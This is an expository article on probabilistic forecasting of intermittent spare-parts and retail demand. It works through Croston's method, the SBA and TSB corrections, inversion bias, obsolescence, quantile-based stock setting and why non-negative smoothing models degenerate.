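# Probabilistic forecasting of intermittent demand with renewal processes, and the limits of Croston's method

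## Intermittent demand and what a forecast of it must provide

Intermittent demand is demand that is zero in many periods and positive in the rest. A depot may go months without a request for a particular aircraft valve, then receive an order for six, then get no more orders for most of a year. Firms forecast demand for such items mainly to decide how many to keep in stock, and methods that work for fast-selling goods do this badly. The standard remedy, which J. D. Croston proposed in 1972, is to forecast how often demand occurs separately from how much customers ask for. Croston's method and its best-known descendants give only an average rate of demand per period, which is not enough to decide how much to stock.

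Spare parts are the usual example. According to Babai and colleagues (2014), intermittent items dominate the stock of the military, the process industries, aerospace, car makers and the IT sector. Forecasters often test their methods on Royal Air Force records of 5,000 parts over 84 months, and *fable.intermittent* (Damato, Zambon and colleagues, 2026) reports that 90 per cent of those monthly figures are zero. Intermittent demand is also common in shops. *Forecasting intermittent and sparse time series* (Türkmen, Januschowski and colleagues, 2021) classes about three quarters of the 30,490 daily Walmart sales series in the M5 forecasting competition as intermittent. Whether a series is intermittent depends partly on the time unit. The textbook chapter *Count data and intermittent demand* points out that a product that sells steadily by the week may sell only on some days and in very few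 hours, so a retailer that moves from weekly to hourly data gets more intermittent series from the same customers.

There is no agreed proportion of zeros that makes a series intermittent. Svetunkov and Sroginis (2025), in *Why do zeroes happen?*, report that practitioners use thresholds of 10, 15 or 20 per cent, none of which has a basis in theory. They prefer to call a series intermittent if its non-zero values occur at irregular frequency. This definition excludes a part that a customer replaces on a fixed schedule, although its sales record has just as many zeros and a forecaster may not know beforehand whether the demand is scheduled or irregular.

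A zero in the data must also mean that there was no demand. If a shop runs out of stock and a customer leaves without buying, the sales record shows zero for a week in which demand was positive. Svetunkov and Sroginis warn that a method fitted to that record ends up forecasting the shop's stockouts. Croston's method treats every zero as a period without demand, so someone has to identify the false zeros first.

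### Counts, interdemand times and sizes

Yₙ denotes the demand in period n. Since most of the Yₙ are zero, it is easier to list only the periods with positive demand. Türkmen and colleagues number these periods i = 1, 2, 3, … and write σ(i) for the i-th one, with σ(0) = 0. The interdemand time Qᵢ = σ(i) − σ(i−1) is the number of periods from one positive demand to the next, and the demand size Mᵢ is the quantity demanded in period σ(i).

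An item with weekly demands 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 7, 1, 0, 0 has positive demand in weeks 3, 8 and 9, so the interdemand times are 3, 5 and 1 and the sizes are 4, 7 and 1. These two lists are enough to reconstruct the first nine weeks exactly. Reconstructing the last two weeks also requires the elapsed time, which is the number of empty periods since the last positive demand (here 2). Croston's method does not use the elapsed time, although for some items it is the most useful fact in the record.

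Conventions for measuring the interval between demands differ. *Count data and intermittent demand* counts only the empty periods between demands, so each interval is one period shorter than the time from one demand to the next. The choice changes the demand rate calculated by dividing size by interval. Five units every four weeks is 1.25 a week, but dividing five by the three empty weeks gives 1.67.

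Two figures summarize a series in this form. The average interdemand interval, p, is the mean of the Qᵢ. It equals 1 when demand occurs in every period and grows as demand gets rarer. The squared coefficient of variation of the sizes, CV², is the variance of the Mᵢ divided by the square of their mean, so it is zero when every order is for the same quantity. Syntetos, Boylan and Croston (2005), in *On the categorization of demand patterns*, put cut-offs at p = 1.32 and CV² = 0.49. A series below both cut-offs is "smooth" and one above both is "lumpy". A series above only the cut-off for p is "intermittent", in a narrower sense of the word, and one above only the cut-off for CV² is "erratic". Of the 3,000 car-industry series on which they checked the scheme, 1,271 were smooth, 974 intermittent, 441 erratic and 314 lumpy.

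The cut-offs come from comparing the theoretical mean squared errors of Croston's method and a corrected version of it, the Syntetos-Boylan approximation (SBA), on demand with purely random timing. In theory, SBA has the lower error whenever p exceeds 1.32 or CV² exceeds 0.49. Below both cut-offs, the boundary between the two methods is a curve. With CV² at 0.15, for instance, SBA already has the lower error from p = 1.20 upwards. *On the categorization of demand patterns* assigns that whole region to Croston's method, on the grounds that the differences there are small. The scheme is therefore a rule for choosing between two point forecasts (single numbers for future demand), not a natural division of demand into kinds. Svetunkov and Sroginis complain that practitioners now sort their items into the four classes and then run, say, a machine-learning method that ignores the classes.

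The scheme accounts for the spread of the sizes but not of the intervals, so it cannot distinguish an item with steady timing from one with haphazard timing.

### One item, two kinds of timing

Suppose customers ask for an item once every four weeks on average, and for five units each time. Its demand rate is 5/4 = 1.25 units a week, p is 4 and CV² is 0. At least two quite different items fit those figures.

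With random timing, each week has a one-in-four chance of a demand, whatever happened in earlier weeks. Many independent customers who each buy rarely would produce roughly this pattern. With regular timing, a demand occurs every fourth week, as it might if a single workshop restocks on a schedule. The chance of four successive weeks without demand is 0.75⁴ = 0.316 under random timing and zero under regular timing. After three weeks without demand, the chance of a demand in the next week is still one in four under random timing, while a demand is certain under regular timing.

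The squared coefficient of variation of the interdemand times would distinguish the two items, since it is 0.75 for the random one and 0 for the regular one. Türkmen and colleagues report values from 0.22 for one set of car parts to 74.3 for the Walmart sales. But they pool all the items in each data set, and mixing fast and slow sellers inflates the value, so it is weak evidence about the timing of any single item.

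### Exponential smoothing forecasts highest just after a demand

Exponential smoothing is a common forecasting routine in stock control. After each period it moves the current estimate a fixed fraction α of the way towards the newest observation:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (observation − old estimate)

For intermittent series, forecasters usually set α between 0.05 and 0.2. Syntetos, Babai and Gardner (2015) note that the smoothing routine treats zero and non-zero periods in the same way. This is a problem because, with α = 0.1, the estimate drops by 10 per cent in every week without demand and jumps whenever a demand occurs.

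Croston (1972) worked out the consequences in *Forecasting and stock control for intermittent demands*. The estimate for the regular item settles into a cycle of 1.45, 1.31, 1.18 and 1.06, returning to 1.45 after the next demand. These average 1.25, so a forecaster who checks the estimates over all weeks will find no bias. But demand depletes stock, so a firm that reorders when stock runs low uses the forecast in the week when it is 1.45, which is 16 per cent too high. Snyder, Ord and Beaumont (2010), in *Forecasting the Intermittent Demand for Slow-Moving Items*, identify this link between demand and reordering as Croston's key insight.

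Random timing makes the error larger. Syntetos (2001), in *Forecasting of Intermittent Demand*, sets out the formulas for the average estimate just after a demand, with μ for the mean size:

- regular timing: αμ / (1 − (1 − α)ᵖ)
- random timing: μ(α + (1 − α)/p)

For the example item with α = 0.1, these come to 1.45 under regular timing and 1.63 under random timing, so the excess under random timing is 30 per cent. With α = 0.2 they come to 1.69 and 2.00. Under regular timing, each demand arrives when the estimate has decayed to its lowest point, so the estimate jumps from there. Under random timing, a demand can arrive at any moment, including right after another one, so the estimate jumps from 1.25 on average. Croston found that constant orders at fixed intervals may lead a firm to hold up to double the stock it needs.

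How much this bias affects a firm depends on when it orders. If the firm reviews stock on fixed dates regardless of sales, it uses the estimate at both high and low points, so the bias averages out, though the estimate still fluctuates. *On the categorization of demand patterns* describes such periodic review as the more common practice for intermittent items, which somewhat weakens Croston's objection.

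Fixed review dates do not correct the direction of the swings, however. As empty weeks go by, the chance of a demand rises for the regular item and stays the same for the random one, but exponential smoothing lowers the forecast for both. *Count data and intermittent demand* makes the same point about an item with a few customers who restock as they run out, for which a long period without demand should raise the forecast. Croston's remedy was to smooth the demand sizes and interdemand times separately, divide the smoothed size by the smoothed time, and update neither in empty weeks. This stops the forecast from falling during those weeks, but it still doesn't rise, and it is still only a rate.

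### Why stock decisions need a quantile

A replenishment order takes time to arrive, so the relevant quantity is lead-time demand, the total demand between placing the order and receiving it. A firm that reviews its stock at intervals adds one review period to this span, because it cannot correct a mistake before the next review. If the whole span is four weeks, mean lead-time demand is 5 units for both versions of the example item.

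The mean is seldom the right amount to hold. Suppose each unit left over costs h, each unit short costs b, and D is lead-time demand. If the firm already plans to hold s units, one more saves b when D exceeds s and costs h otherwise. Adding it is worthwhile as long as b × P(D > s) is larger than h × P(D ≤ s), so the firm should stop at the smallest s for which P(D ≤ s) reaches b/(b + h). This s is the b/(b + h) quantile of lead-time demand. If a shortage costs nine times as much as a leftover, the firm needs the 90 per cent quantile. If the two cost the same, it needs the median, not the mean. In practice shortages usually cost more, which is why Damato and colleagues say that inventory control requires the upper tail of the distribution.

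For the example item the full distribution is short enough to write down.

| Total demand over four weeks | Probability, random timing | Probability of this total or less, random timing | Probability, regular timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.316 | 0.316 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.422 | 0.738 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.211 | 0.949 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.047 | 0.996 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.004 | 1.000 | 0 |

Five units always suffice for the regular item but fall short in about one lead time out of four for the random item. The random item's 90 per cent quantile is 10 units, and its 95 per cent quantile is 15, because 10 units cover only 94.9 per cent of cases. The two items need different stock although both have a rate of 1.25, so no single safety factor applied to that rate could give the right stock for both.

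Demand patterns with the same average rate can differ in order size as well as timing. *Count data and intermittent demand* compares one unit every 10 weeks with ten units every 100 weeks. Both average 0.1 units a week, so a point forecast of 0.1 is correct for both, but to fill the next order a firm needs one unit in stock in the first case and ten in the second.

Some firms set a target for the fill rate, the share of demand they serve from the shelf, instead of for the probability of running out. Setting stock to meet a fill-rate target requires the same distribution. For a 90 per cent target, Snyder and colleagues simulate many possible demand sequences and raise the stock level until average sales reach the target. With random timing, 5 units on hand would serve 68 per cent of four weeks' demand and 10 units would serve 94.5 per cent.

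### What makes forecasts consistent

A planner may want several figures for one item, such as the mean for next week, the chance of a month without demand, and the 90 per cent quantile over the lead time. These can contradict one another if they come from different sources. For example, a common rule for safety stock assumes that demand is normally distributed around the mean. Over four weeks, demand for the random item has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 4.33, and a normal distribution with those values gives a 12 per cent probability of demand below zero. It gives no probability to demand of exactly zero, which happens in nearly a third of lead times.

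Adding up quantiles causes a less visible error. For a single week, the 90 per cent quantile of the random item is 5, because demand is zero in only 75 per cent of weeks. Four of these add up to 20, twice the true four-week quantile. Quantiles, unlike means, do not generally add over weeks, so a forecaster has to calculate the four-week quantile from the probabilities of whole four-week sequences.

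For stock control, forecasts are consistent when the means, the quantiles and the totals over several periods all follow from one probability model of the demand series, and that model allows only values that demand can take. Türkmen and colleagues appear to mean this when they credit renewal processes with "consistent probabilistic forecasts" that Croston's method cannot supply. In a renewal process, the times between demands are independent draws from one distribution.

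Elsewhere, the same paper uses "consistent" in its older statistical sense, in which an estimator is consistent if it converges to the true value as the data grow. The plain average of all the random item's interdemand times converges to 4. An exponentially smoothed average with a fixed α does not converge, because the latest observations keep their weight however long the record gets. With α = 0.1, it keeps varying around 4 with a standard deviation of about 0.8.

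A forecast can have either property without the other. A forecaster who wrongly assumes random timing for the regular item gets figures that are consistent with each other, but holds 10 units where 5 would be enough. Another forecaster may estimate the mean and variance of the random item almost exactly from a very long record, but using them in a normal distribution still gives negative demand some probability.

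## How Croston's method, SBA and TSB compute a forecast

Croston's method, its corrected version SBA and the Teunter-Syntetos-Babai method (TSB) all combine an estimate of how much customers order with an estimate of how often they order. They differ in how they turn the timing of past demands into a rate, and in whether the forecast changes during periods without demand. The arithmetic is simple enough to do in a spreadsheet, and *Count data and intermittent demand* gives this simplicity as one reason why firms use Croston's method so widely. *Intermittent demand* (Teunter, Syntetos and Babai, 2011), which introduced TSB, notes that planning products such as SAP and Forecast Pro include Croston's method.

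### What each method stores and updates

M̂ denotes the smoothed demand size, Q̂ the smoothed interdemand time, and θ̂ the smoothed probability that a period has a demand. The smoothing constant is α for sizes and β for timing. Croston used the same value for both, but C. R. Schultz proposed separate values in 1987.

| | Croston | SBA | TSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | M̂, Q̂, periods since last demand | M̂, Q̂, periods since last demand | M̂, θ̂ |
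| After an empty period | M̂ and Q̂ stay the same | M̂ and Q̂ stay the same | θ̂ becomes (1 − β)θ̂ |
| After a demand of size M | M̂ moves by α(M − M̂), Q̂ by β(Q − Q̂) | M̂ moves by α(M − M̂), Q̂ by β(Q − Q̂) | M̂ moves by α(M − M̂), θ̂ by β(1 − θ̂) |
| Forecast per period | M̂/Q̂ | (1 − β/2) × M̂/Q̂ | θ̂ × M̂ |

Croston's method and SBA count the periods since the last demand only to obtain the interval Q when the next demand arrives. TSB needs no counter, because it records each period as 1 if it had demand and 0 if not, and smooths these values.

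Each of the three methods gives the same forecast for every future period, so its forecast for a four-week lead time is four times its weekly forecast. If demand occurs in every period, Q̂ settles at 1 and Croston's method becomes ordinary exponential smoothing, which is why Syntetos describes it as usable for a firm's whole range of items.

### One update by hand

Suppose the estimates for an item are M̂ = 5, Q̂ = 4 and θ̂ = 0.25, and both smoothing constants are 0.1. Croston's method and TSB forecast 1.25 units a week, and SBA forecasts 0.95 × 1.25 ≈ 1.19.

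The next week has no demand, so the Croston and SBA forecasts do not change. TSB lowers θ̂ to 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225, which reduces its forecast to 1.13.

In the week after that, customers order nine units. Two weeks have passed since the previous demand, so Q = 2 and the updates are:

- size: 5 + 0.1 × (9 − 5) = 5.4
- interdemand time: 4 + 0.1 × (2 − 4) = 3.8
- probability: 0.225 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.225) = 0.3025

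Croston's method now forecasts 5.4/3.8 = 1.42, SBA 0.95 × 1.42 = 1.35, and TSB 0.3025 × 5.4 = 1.63.

TSB moved furthest mainly because of the smoothing constant. It updates its timing estimate in every period, while Croston's method does so only when a demand occurs, here about every fourth period. Babai, Syntetos and Teunter (2014), in *Intermittent demand forecasting*, calculate that the two forecasts vary by about the same amount if the TSB constant is the Croston constant divided by the mean interdemand time. Here that gives β = 0.025, with which TSB also forecasts 1.42 after the demand of nine. When both methods use β = 0.1, the difference between their forecasts is largely due to TSB's faster smoothing.

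### Why Croston's forecast is too high on average

Croston presented his method as unbiased, but in tests its advantage over simpler methods was smaller than its theory suggested. Syntetos and Boylan (2001), in *On the bias of intermittent demand estimates*, looked for the cause and found a mistake in the derivation. Croston had taken the mean of the ratio M̂/Q̂ to be the mean of M̂ divided by the mean of Q̂. Sizes and interdemand times are independent in his model, so the mean of the ratio is the mean of M̂ times the mean of 1/Q̂. The mean of 1/Q̂ is larger than 1 over the mean of Q̂ whenever Q̂ varies, and this difference produces an upward bias called the inversion bias.

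The example item with random timing shows how the bias arises. With β = 0.1, its Q̂ varies around 4 with a standard deviation of about 0.8. Suppose for simplicity that Q̂ is 3.2 half the time and 4.8 the other half. The forecasts are then 5/3.2 = 1.56 and 5/4.8 = 1.04, which average 1.30 instead of 5/4 = 1.25. The average is too high because underestimating Q raises the forecast by more than overestimating Q by the same amount lowers it.

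For the general formula, write p for the mean interdemand time and expand 1/Q̂ around it to second order:

1/Q̂ ≈ 1/p − (Q̂ − p)/p² + (Q̂ − p)²/p³

The middle term averages to zero, which leaves a mean of 1/p + Var(Q̂)/p³. In the long run, smoothing multiplies the variance of a single interdemand time by β/(2 − β), and under random timing that variance is p(p − 1). With μ for the mean size, this gives

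mean Croston forecast ≈ (μ/p) × [1 + β/(2 − β) × (p − 1)/p]

For the example item, the bracketed factor is 1 + 0.0526 × 0.75 = 1.039, so the mean forecast is 1.30. The bias grows with the smoothing constant and reaches 13 per cent at β = 0.3.

SBA, which Syntetos and Boylan (2005) tested in *The accuracy of intermittent demand estimates*, multiplies Croston's forecast by 1 − β/2. The mean forecast becomes (μ/p) × [1 − β/(2p)], or about 1.23 for the example item, which is slightly too low, whereas Croston's is too high. The error shrinks as demand gets rarer. It is largest for items with demand in every period, where there is no inversion bias and the factor takes 5 per cent off a correct forecast. SY, an alternative from Syntetos's thesis, avoids this by also subtracting β/2 from Q̂ in the denominator. It gives almost exactly 1.25 for the random item and is also right when p is 1, but its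 forecasts vary more than SBA's.

SBA's correction assumes that demand occurs at random times. If an item has demand exactly every fourth week, Q̂ does not vary, so Croston's method correctly forecasts 1.25 and SBA's forecast of 1.19 is too low.

The bias gets much worse if a method inverts each interdemand time before averaging. In 2004, Levén and Segerstedt proposed dividing each demand's size by its interdemand time and smoothing the result, which they presented as a simpler way to remove Croston's bias (recounted in Prestwich, Tarim and colleagues, 2013, *Forecasting Intermittent Demand by Hyperbolic-Exponential Smoothing*). For the random item, the mean of 5/Q is 2.31, almost double the true rate, because the frequent one-week gaps each contribute a 5.

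TSB has no inversion bias because it multiplies by a probability instead of dividing by a time. Its forecast for the random item averages 1.25 over all weeks. But if every order is for five units, TSB is identical to exponential smoothing of the demand itself, so it has the fault that led Croston to develop his method. Its forecast is too high just after a demand, averaging 1.63 with β = 0.1 and 1.34 with β = 0.025. Babai and colleagues acknowledge this bias at "issue points", the periods with a demand.

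### Items that go out of use

Suppose eight weeks without demand follow the demand of nine units. Croston's method still forecasts 1.42 and SBA 1.35. With β = 0.1, TSB multiplies its demand probability by 0.9 in each of those weeks, so its forecast falls to 0.70.

If customers stop using a part, Croston's method and SBA keep forecasting the old rate forever, because they update the forecast only when a demand occurs. This is easy to miss in an automated system with thousands of items. Prestwich and colleagues describe a company that had to add a rule to Croston's method to forecast zero for any item without demand for two years.

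Teunter and colleagues collect figures on how common dead stock is. At one large petrochemical company, 54 per cent of the stocked parts had no demand for five years. At the US Department of Defense, 18 per cent of spare parts, worth $1.5 billion, had no demand. These figures do not measure how much of the dead stock a better forecast would have avoided, and Teunter and colleagues accept that bad management may have caused some of it.

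A falling forecast is a problem if the item is still in use. If demand has a one-in-four chance of occurring each week, independently of other weeks, one demand in ten is followed by at least eight empty weeks (0.75⁸ = 0.10). TSB with β = 0.1 would therefore regularly cut the forecast by more than half for an item whose demand has not changed.

Prestwich and colleagues have proposed two gentler declines, which both keep Croston's updates at a demand and change only what happens in between. In the first, from 2013, the forecast after τ empty periods is

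M̂ / (Q̂ + βτ/2)

The method uses Bayesian reasoning. It treats the current estimate as if it came from 2/β imaginary demands spread over 2Q̂/β imaginary periods, then adds the real empty periods to the imaginary ones. In the worked example, the estimate starts at 20 demands in 76 weeks, and eight empty weeks make it 20 in 84. Prestwich and colleagues chose 2/β so that the average forecast would match SBA's. As empty periods accumulate, the forecast falls along a hyperbola, quickly at first and then ever more slowly.

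The second variant, by Prestwich, Tarim and Rossi (2020), in *Intermittency and obsolescence*, falls in a straight line and stays at zero once it gets there:

(M̂/Q̂) × (1 − βτ/(2Q̂)), or zero if this is negative

The table below shows the forecasts for the worked example after the demand of nine. The smoothing constants are 0.1 unless the table gives another value.

| Empty weeks | Croston | TSB | TSB, β = 0.025 | Hyperbolic | Linear |
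|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.42 | 1.63 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.70 | 1.16 | 1.29 | 1.27 |
| 24 | 1.42 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 1.08 | 0.97 |
| 76 | 1.42 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0 |

The linear forecast reaches zero, but only after 76 weeks. With monthly data and the same estimates, it would take more than six years, much longer than the company's improvised two-year rule.

*Intermittency and obsolescence* ranks the linear variant best for sudden obsolescence by comparing the errors each method would make if a system kept forecasting forever after the last demand. The argument is weaker than it looks. If f₀ is the forecast at the last demand, the later forecasts add up to f₀/β for TSB and f₀Q̂/β for the linear variant, while the sum for the hyperbolic one is infinite. TSB and the linear variant tie once the TSB constant is divided by Q̂, as Prestwich and colleagues acknowledge. For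 squared errors they give TSB a total of (f₀/β)², which is the square of the sum rather than the sum of the squares. The correct total is f₀²/(β(2 − β)), which with matched constants is about a quarter lower than the linear variant's. The only remaining measure is the share of periods in which each method has the smallest error. The linear variant's share is 100 per cent in the long run because its forecast is exactly zero, and the two-year rule would achieve the same share.

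The methods had nearly equal errors in experiments by Prestwich and colleagues. On simulated demand that stops halfway through, with large variable orders and an initial demand probability of 0.5, the best root mean squared errors were 2.938 for TSB, 2.939 for the linear variant and 2.949 for the hyperbolic variant. They also used 24 months of real records for 8,727 spare parts, of which 5,145 had almost no demand in the second year. On those 5,145 parts, errors relative to a forecast that repeats the last observation were 0.785 for the linear variant, 0.787 for plain exponential smoothing, and 0.793 for both TSB and the hyperbolic variant. If the choice of decay curve mattered much in practice, the errors on these parts should have differed more.

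### Which method forecasts best on real data

Early evidence that Croston's method outperforms exponential smoothing was mixed. According to Snyder and colleagues, Willemain and co-workers found in 1994 that the method gave substantial gains in simulations but only modest ones on real data for forecasts one period ahead. Johnston and Boylan replied that gains should appear only where the time between demands is well above the review period, and in simulations they found the threshold to be 1.25 review periods. In a 1997 simulation study, Sani and Kingsman found that Croston's method did well but a simple moving average did best overall.

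SBA has a better record. In 2005, Syntetos and Boylan compared it with Croston's method, exponential smoothing and a 13-period moving average on 3,000 car-industry series, and SBA was the most accurate. SBA also performed best in their later stock-control simulation of 3,000 items, described in *On the stock control performance of intermittent demand estimators* (2006). Eaves and Kingsman independently tested 18,750 Royal Air Force items in 2004. They found little difference between SBA and exponential smoothing on the usual error measures, but SBA needed clearly less stock under a given safety-stock policy.

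Babai and colleagues ran the broadest comparison that includes TSB. They tested the methods on 3,000 car-industry items over 24 months and on the standard set of 5,000 RAF parts. For each method, they chose the smoothing constants that gave the lowest mean squared error across all items. A positive mean error in the table means the forecasts were too high on average.

| Method | Car parts, mean error | Car parts, mean squared error | RAF, mean error | RAF, mean squared error |
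|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | −0.07 | 75.0 | −0.12 | 233.8 |
| Croston | 0.12 | 75.1 | 0.41 | 232.9 |
| SBA | −0.11 | 74.9 | 0.16 | 231.0 |
| TSB | −0.06 | 75.0 | −0.18 | 232.2 |
| Always zero | −4.42 | 146.2 | −1.34 | 238.2 |

SBA has the lowest squared error on both data sets, by about 1 per cent or less. On the RAF parts, even always forecasting zero gives a squared error only 3 per cent higher than SBA's. This small gap reflects how squared error behaves on such sparse data more than any merit in forecasting zero.

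Croston's bias on the RAF parts is 0.41 on a mean demand of 1.34, or 31 per cent. The inversion bias formula gives only about 10 per cent for the constant used, β = 0.2, so most of the bias must come from elsewhere, probably in part from the starting value. Babai and colleagues set the starting interdemand time to the average over the first 36 months, which includes only completed intervals and leaves out the unfinished one at the end. For a part that customers need every nine months, that unfinished interval averages about eight months, so the starting interdemand time is too short and the forecast too high.

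The similarity of the scores is less surprising given how little data the methods have. The typical RAF part has a demand every nine months, so about five fall in the 48 months of the test. With β = 0.1, the starting value still has 59 per cent of the weight in Q̂ after five updates. Tuning the constants for each item also fails for lack of data. When Babai and colleagues tried this on the RAF parts, the squared error of SBA rose from 231 to 264, and the other smoothing methods got worse by similar amounts.

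Babai and colleagues also simulated stock control, comparing the stock held and the backorders incurred under each method. For the car parts, the results were nearly the same. For the RAF parts, Croston's method was clearly the best, despite having the largest bias of the smoothing methods. This held even for the 190 RAF parts with steadily falling demand, where TSB should have had the advantage. TSB did best on the 469 car parts with falling demand. Babai and colleagues call the RAF result surprising and suggest that the extreme lumpiness of the data may explain it. The result also conflicts with Eaves and Kingsman's finding on other RAF items, so it seems unsafe to assume that a ranking from one stock-control study will hold in another, even within the same organization.

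Teunter and Duncan (2006), in *Forecasting intermittent demand*, argue that error measures calculated period by period are unsuitable for intermittent demand. They compared the service levels that RAF stock would have achieved with the target levels, and Croston's method, a variant of it and bootstrapping (resampling past demand) performed clearly better than the other methods. *Count data and intermittent demand* concludes that no other method has consistently beaten Croston's method with the SBA correction. Türkmen, Januschowski and colleagues (2020), in *Intermittent Demand Forecasting with Renewal Processes*, interpret the comparison by Babai and colleagues as giving no strong evidence for any of the point methods. On this evidence, SBA is a reasonable default and TSB is worth considering where many items are going out of use, although switching between them would probably bring a firm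 little benefit.

### A rate without a spread

All three methods estimate the demand rate but not how far actual demand may lie from it. Formulas exist for the variance of these forecasts, but they only measure how much the estimated rate varies. With β = 0.1, Croston's forecast for the random item has a standard deviation of about 0.25, while weekly demand has a standard deviation of 2.17.

Croston knew that a rate was not enough and wrote that the rules for safety stock would also need adjusting. His rule, as Syntetos gives it, raises stock after each demand to M̂ plus a safety factor times the average forecast error of the demand sizes. This allows for variation in the size of an order but not for a second order arriving before the replenishment does. If every order is for five units, the errors are zero and the rule sets stock at five, which is right when orders arrive at regular intervals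 but too little when they arrive at random.

A common alternative is to estimate the spread separately. In their stock simulation, Babai and colleagues multiplied the forecast by the number of periods to cover, then added a safety factor times the square root of the product of that number and the smoothed mean squared error. With a steady forecast of 1.25, the example item has a mean squared error of 4.69 under both random and regular timing, because demand is five in a quarter of the weeks either way. With a safety factor of 1.28, the usual value for 90 per cent cover, the formula gives 10.5 units over four weeks in both cases, although the item with regular timing needs only five.

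The widely used R package forecast computes no prediction intervals for Croston's method because, as Hyndman explains in the help page *Forecasts for intermittent demand using Croston's method*, the method has "no underlying stochastic model". The function returns point forecasts, with a default smoothing constant of 0.1. A newer R package, fable, leaves out forecast distributions for the same reason, according to its help page, *Croston's method*. Unless the user sets the smoothing constants, fable also searches for the best ones for each series, and this item-by-item tuning made forecasts worse in the tests by Babai and colleagues. The help page mentions plans to add distributions later, using the "equivalent stochastic models" that Shenstone and Hyndman studied in 2005, although their study found that any such model has serious defects.

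## Why no well-behaved probability model produces these forecasts

To get a distribution from Croston's method, a forecaster could find a probability model of demand for which the method's forecasts are optimal, then take its quantiles. A forecast is usually called optimal if it equals the mean of the next observation given all past ones, because that mean minimizes the expected squared error. Exponential smoothing has such a model for fast-selling goods, but that model allows negative orders when applied to intermittent demand. If forecasters rule out negative orders and keep the smoothing rule, the simulated demand eventually stops varying.

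### Croston's own model calls for a plain average

Croston proposed a model in which demand sizes are independent draws from one normal distribution and interdemand times are independent draws from one geometric distribution, which describes waiting times when every period has the same chance of a demand. The model is good except that normal demand sizes can be negative, but exponential smoothing is a poor way to estimate it. If all interdemand times come from the same distribution, an old one is as informative as a recent one, so they should get equal weight.

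A plain average of n independent draws has 1/n times the variance of a single draw. For a smoothed average, the multiple is α/(2 − α) however long the record. With α = 0.1, smoothing is therefore only as accurate as a plain average of 19 demands. For the example item with random timing, the standard deviation of the average interdemand time after 100 demands is 0.35 with a plain average and 0.79 with smoothing.

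Forecasters smooth anyway because they suspect changes in demand over time and want their forecasts to follow them. Türkmen and colleagues point out that this contradicts Croston's model, which rules out such changes.

The evidence is mixed on whether real demand changes enough to justify smoothing. Sandmann and Bober, in *Stochastic models for intermittent demands forecasting and stock control*, tested 54 slow-moving items from the medical-equipment business of Siemens, using monthly records from September 1994 to May 2008. At the 5 per cent level, they rejected independence between successive values for only two items, about as many as chance would produce. They conclude that the smoothing is at fault and that Croston's assumption of independence is sound. But slow-moving items have few interdemand times, so the test would probably miss a gradual drift. Willemain and co-workers also found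 correlation between successive interdemand times in their own data.

### The process for which smoothing is optimal

Exponential smoothing is optimal for a process that statisticians call ARIMA(0,1,1). It has a level L that shifts a little with every observation X:

Xᵢ = Lᵢ₋₁ + εᵢ

Lᵢ = Lᵢ₋₁ + αεᵢ

The error εᵢ has a mean of zero whatever happened before. A fraction α of each error is permanently added to the level, and the rest affects only the current observation. The changes in the series are therefore Xᵢ − Xᵢ₋₁ = εᵢ − (1 − α)εᵢ₋₁. In the name ARIMA(0,1,1), the 0 means that this equation includes no past differences, the first 1 means that the series is differenced once, and the second 1 means that the equation includes one past error.

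Because εᵢ is the difference between the observation and the previous level, the second equation is the exponential smoothing update. The mean of the next observation is the current level, so the smoothed value is the optimal forecast. In this model, α is a property of the demand itself, and a forecaster can estimate it from the data. Croston also considered this process as an alternative model for the sizes.

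With normally distributed errors, the process does not suit intermittent demand. Interdemand times are whole numbers of periods, and the shortest possible time is one period. A normal distribution with the random item's mean of 4 and standard deviation of 3.46 gives a 12 per cent probability of a negative time and a 7 per cent probability of a time between zero and one. It also gives fractional times above one.

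The problem grows with the forecast horizon. If σ² is the variance of the errors, the variance of the value h demands ahead is σ²(1 + (h − 1)α²), because the level drifts like a random walk. With α = 0.1, the probability of a negative interdemand time rises to 21 per cent by the hundredth demand, and the level itself is certain to fall below zero eventually.

Croston's method also divides by the smoothed interdemand time. If that time is normally distributed, it can be close to zero, and dividing by such values gives results so extreme that the ratio has no mean. Akram, Hyndman and Ord (2008), in *Exponential smoothing and non-negative data*, found the same defect in several smoothing models that divide by a level. Those models' forecasts for three or more periods ahead have undefined means and infinite variances.

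### Non-negative series stop varying

Suppose a modeller keeps the smoothing rule and replaces the normal distribution with one that cannot produce negative values. The new distribution can have any shape, and its shape can depend on the current level, as long as its mean equals that level. This freedom does not help, for the following reasons:

1. The mean of the next level, given the past, is the current level. A sequence with this property is a martingale. A gambler's fortune in a fair game is an example.
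2. A martingale that cannot fall below zero converges to some finite value. If it kept swinging between, say, 3 and 5 forever, someone could bet on it at every 3 and stop at every 5, and so make an unlimited expected profit from a fair game with a limited possible loss.
3. Each change in the level is α times the forecast error. Once the level has converged, the changes shrink to nothing, so the errors do too, and the observations converge to the same value as the level.

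If demand comes in whole units, the third step means that a simulated series ends up repeating one number forever. Grunwald, Hamza and Hyndman (1997), in *Some properties and generalizations of nonnegative Bayesian time-series models*, proved that under very mild conditions, almost all series simulated from a broad class of models converge to a constant. They began with a Bayesian forecasting model, the "power steady model", and extended their findings to non-negative models built on exponentially weighted averages.

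Point forecasts do not reveal this problem, because the mean of the level over all simulated series never changes. A few series with very high demand can balance many with hardly any. The problem affects the rest of the distribution, including the quantiles a firm needs to set stock.

### Under TSB, demand stops or never pauses

TSB gives the simplest case. Suppose a demand occurs in the next period with probability θ, and θ then follows the TSB update, rising after a demand and falling after an empty period. The mean of the new value is

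θ × [θ + β(1 − θ)] + (1 − θ) × (1 − β)θ = θ

so θ is a martingale. It also stays between 0 and 1, so it must converge. It cannot converge to anything in between, because from there each period moves it by at least β times the smaller of θ and 1 − θ, and moves of that size never die out. The limit is therefore 0 or 1. Since the mean of θ stays at its starting value θ₀, the limit is 1 with probability θ₀ and 0 with probability 1 − θ₀.

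For the example item, θ₀ is 0.25, so one in four simulated futures ends with a demand every week, and the rest end with no demand at all.

The speed of this process depends on β. The change in θ each period has variance β²θ(1 − θ), so the mean of θ² grows by the mean of that variance, and the mean of θ(1 − θ) is multiplied by 1 − β². Since θ(1 − θ) is largest at θ = 0.5 and zero at θ = 0 and θ = 1, its mean measures how far the simulated series still are from their final state. This mean halves in 69 periods for β = 0.1, in 17 for β = 0.2 and in about 1,100 for β = 0.025.

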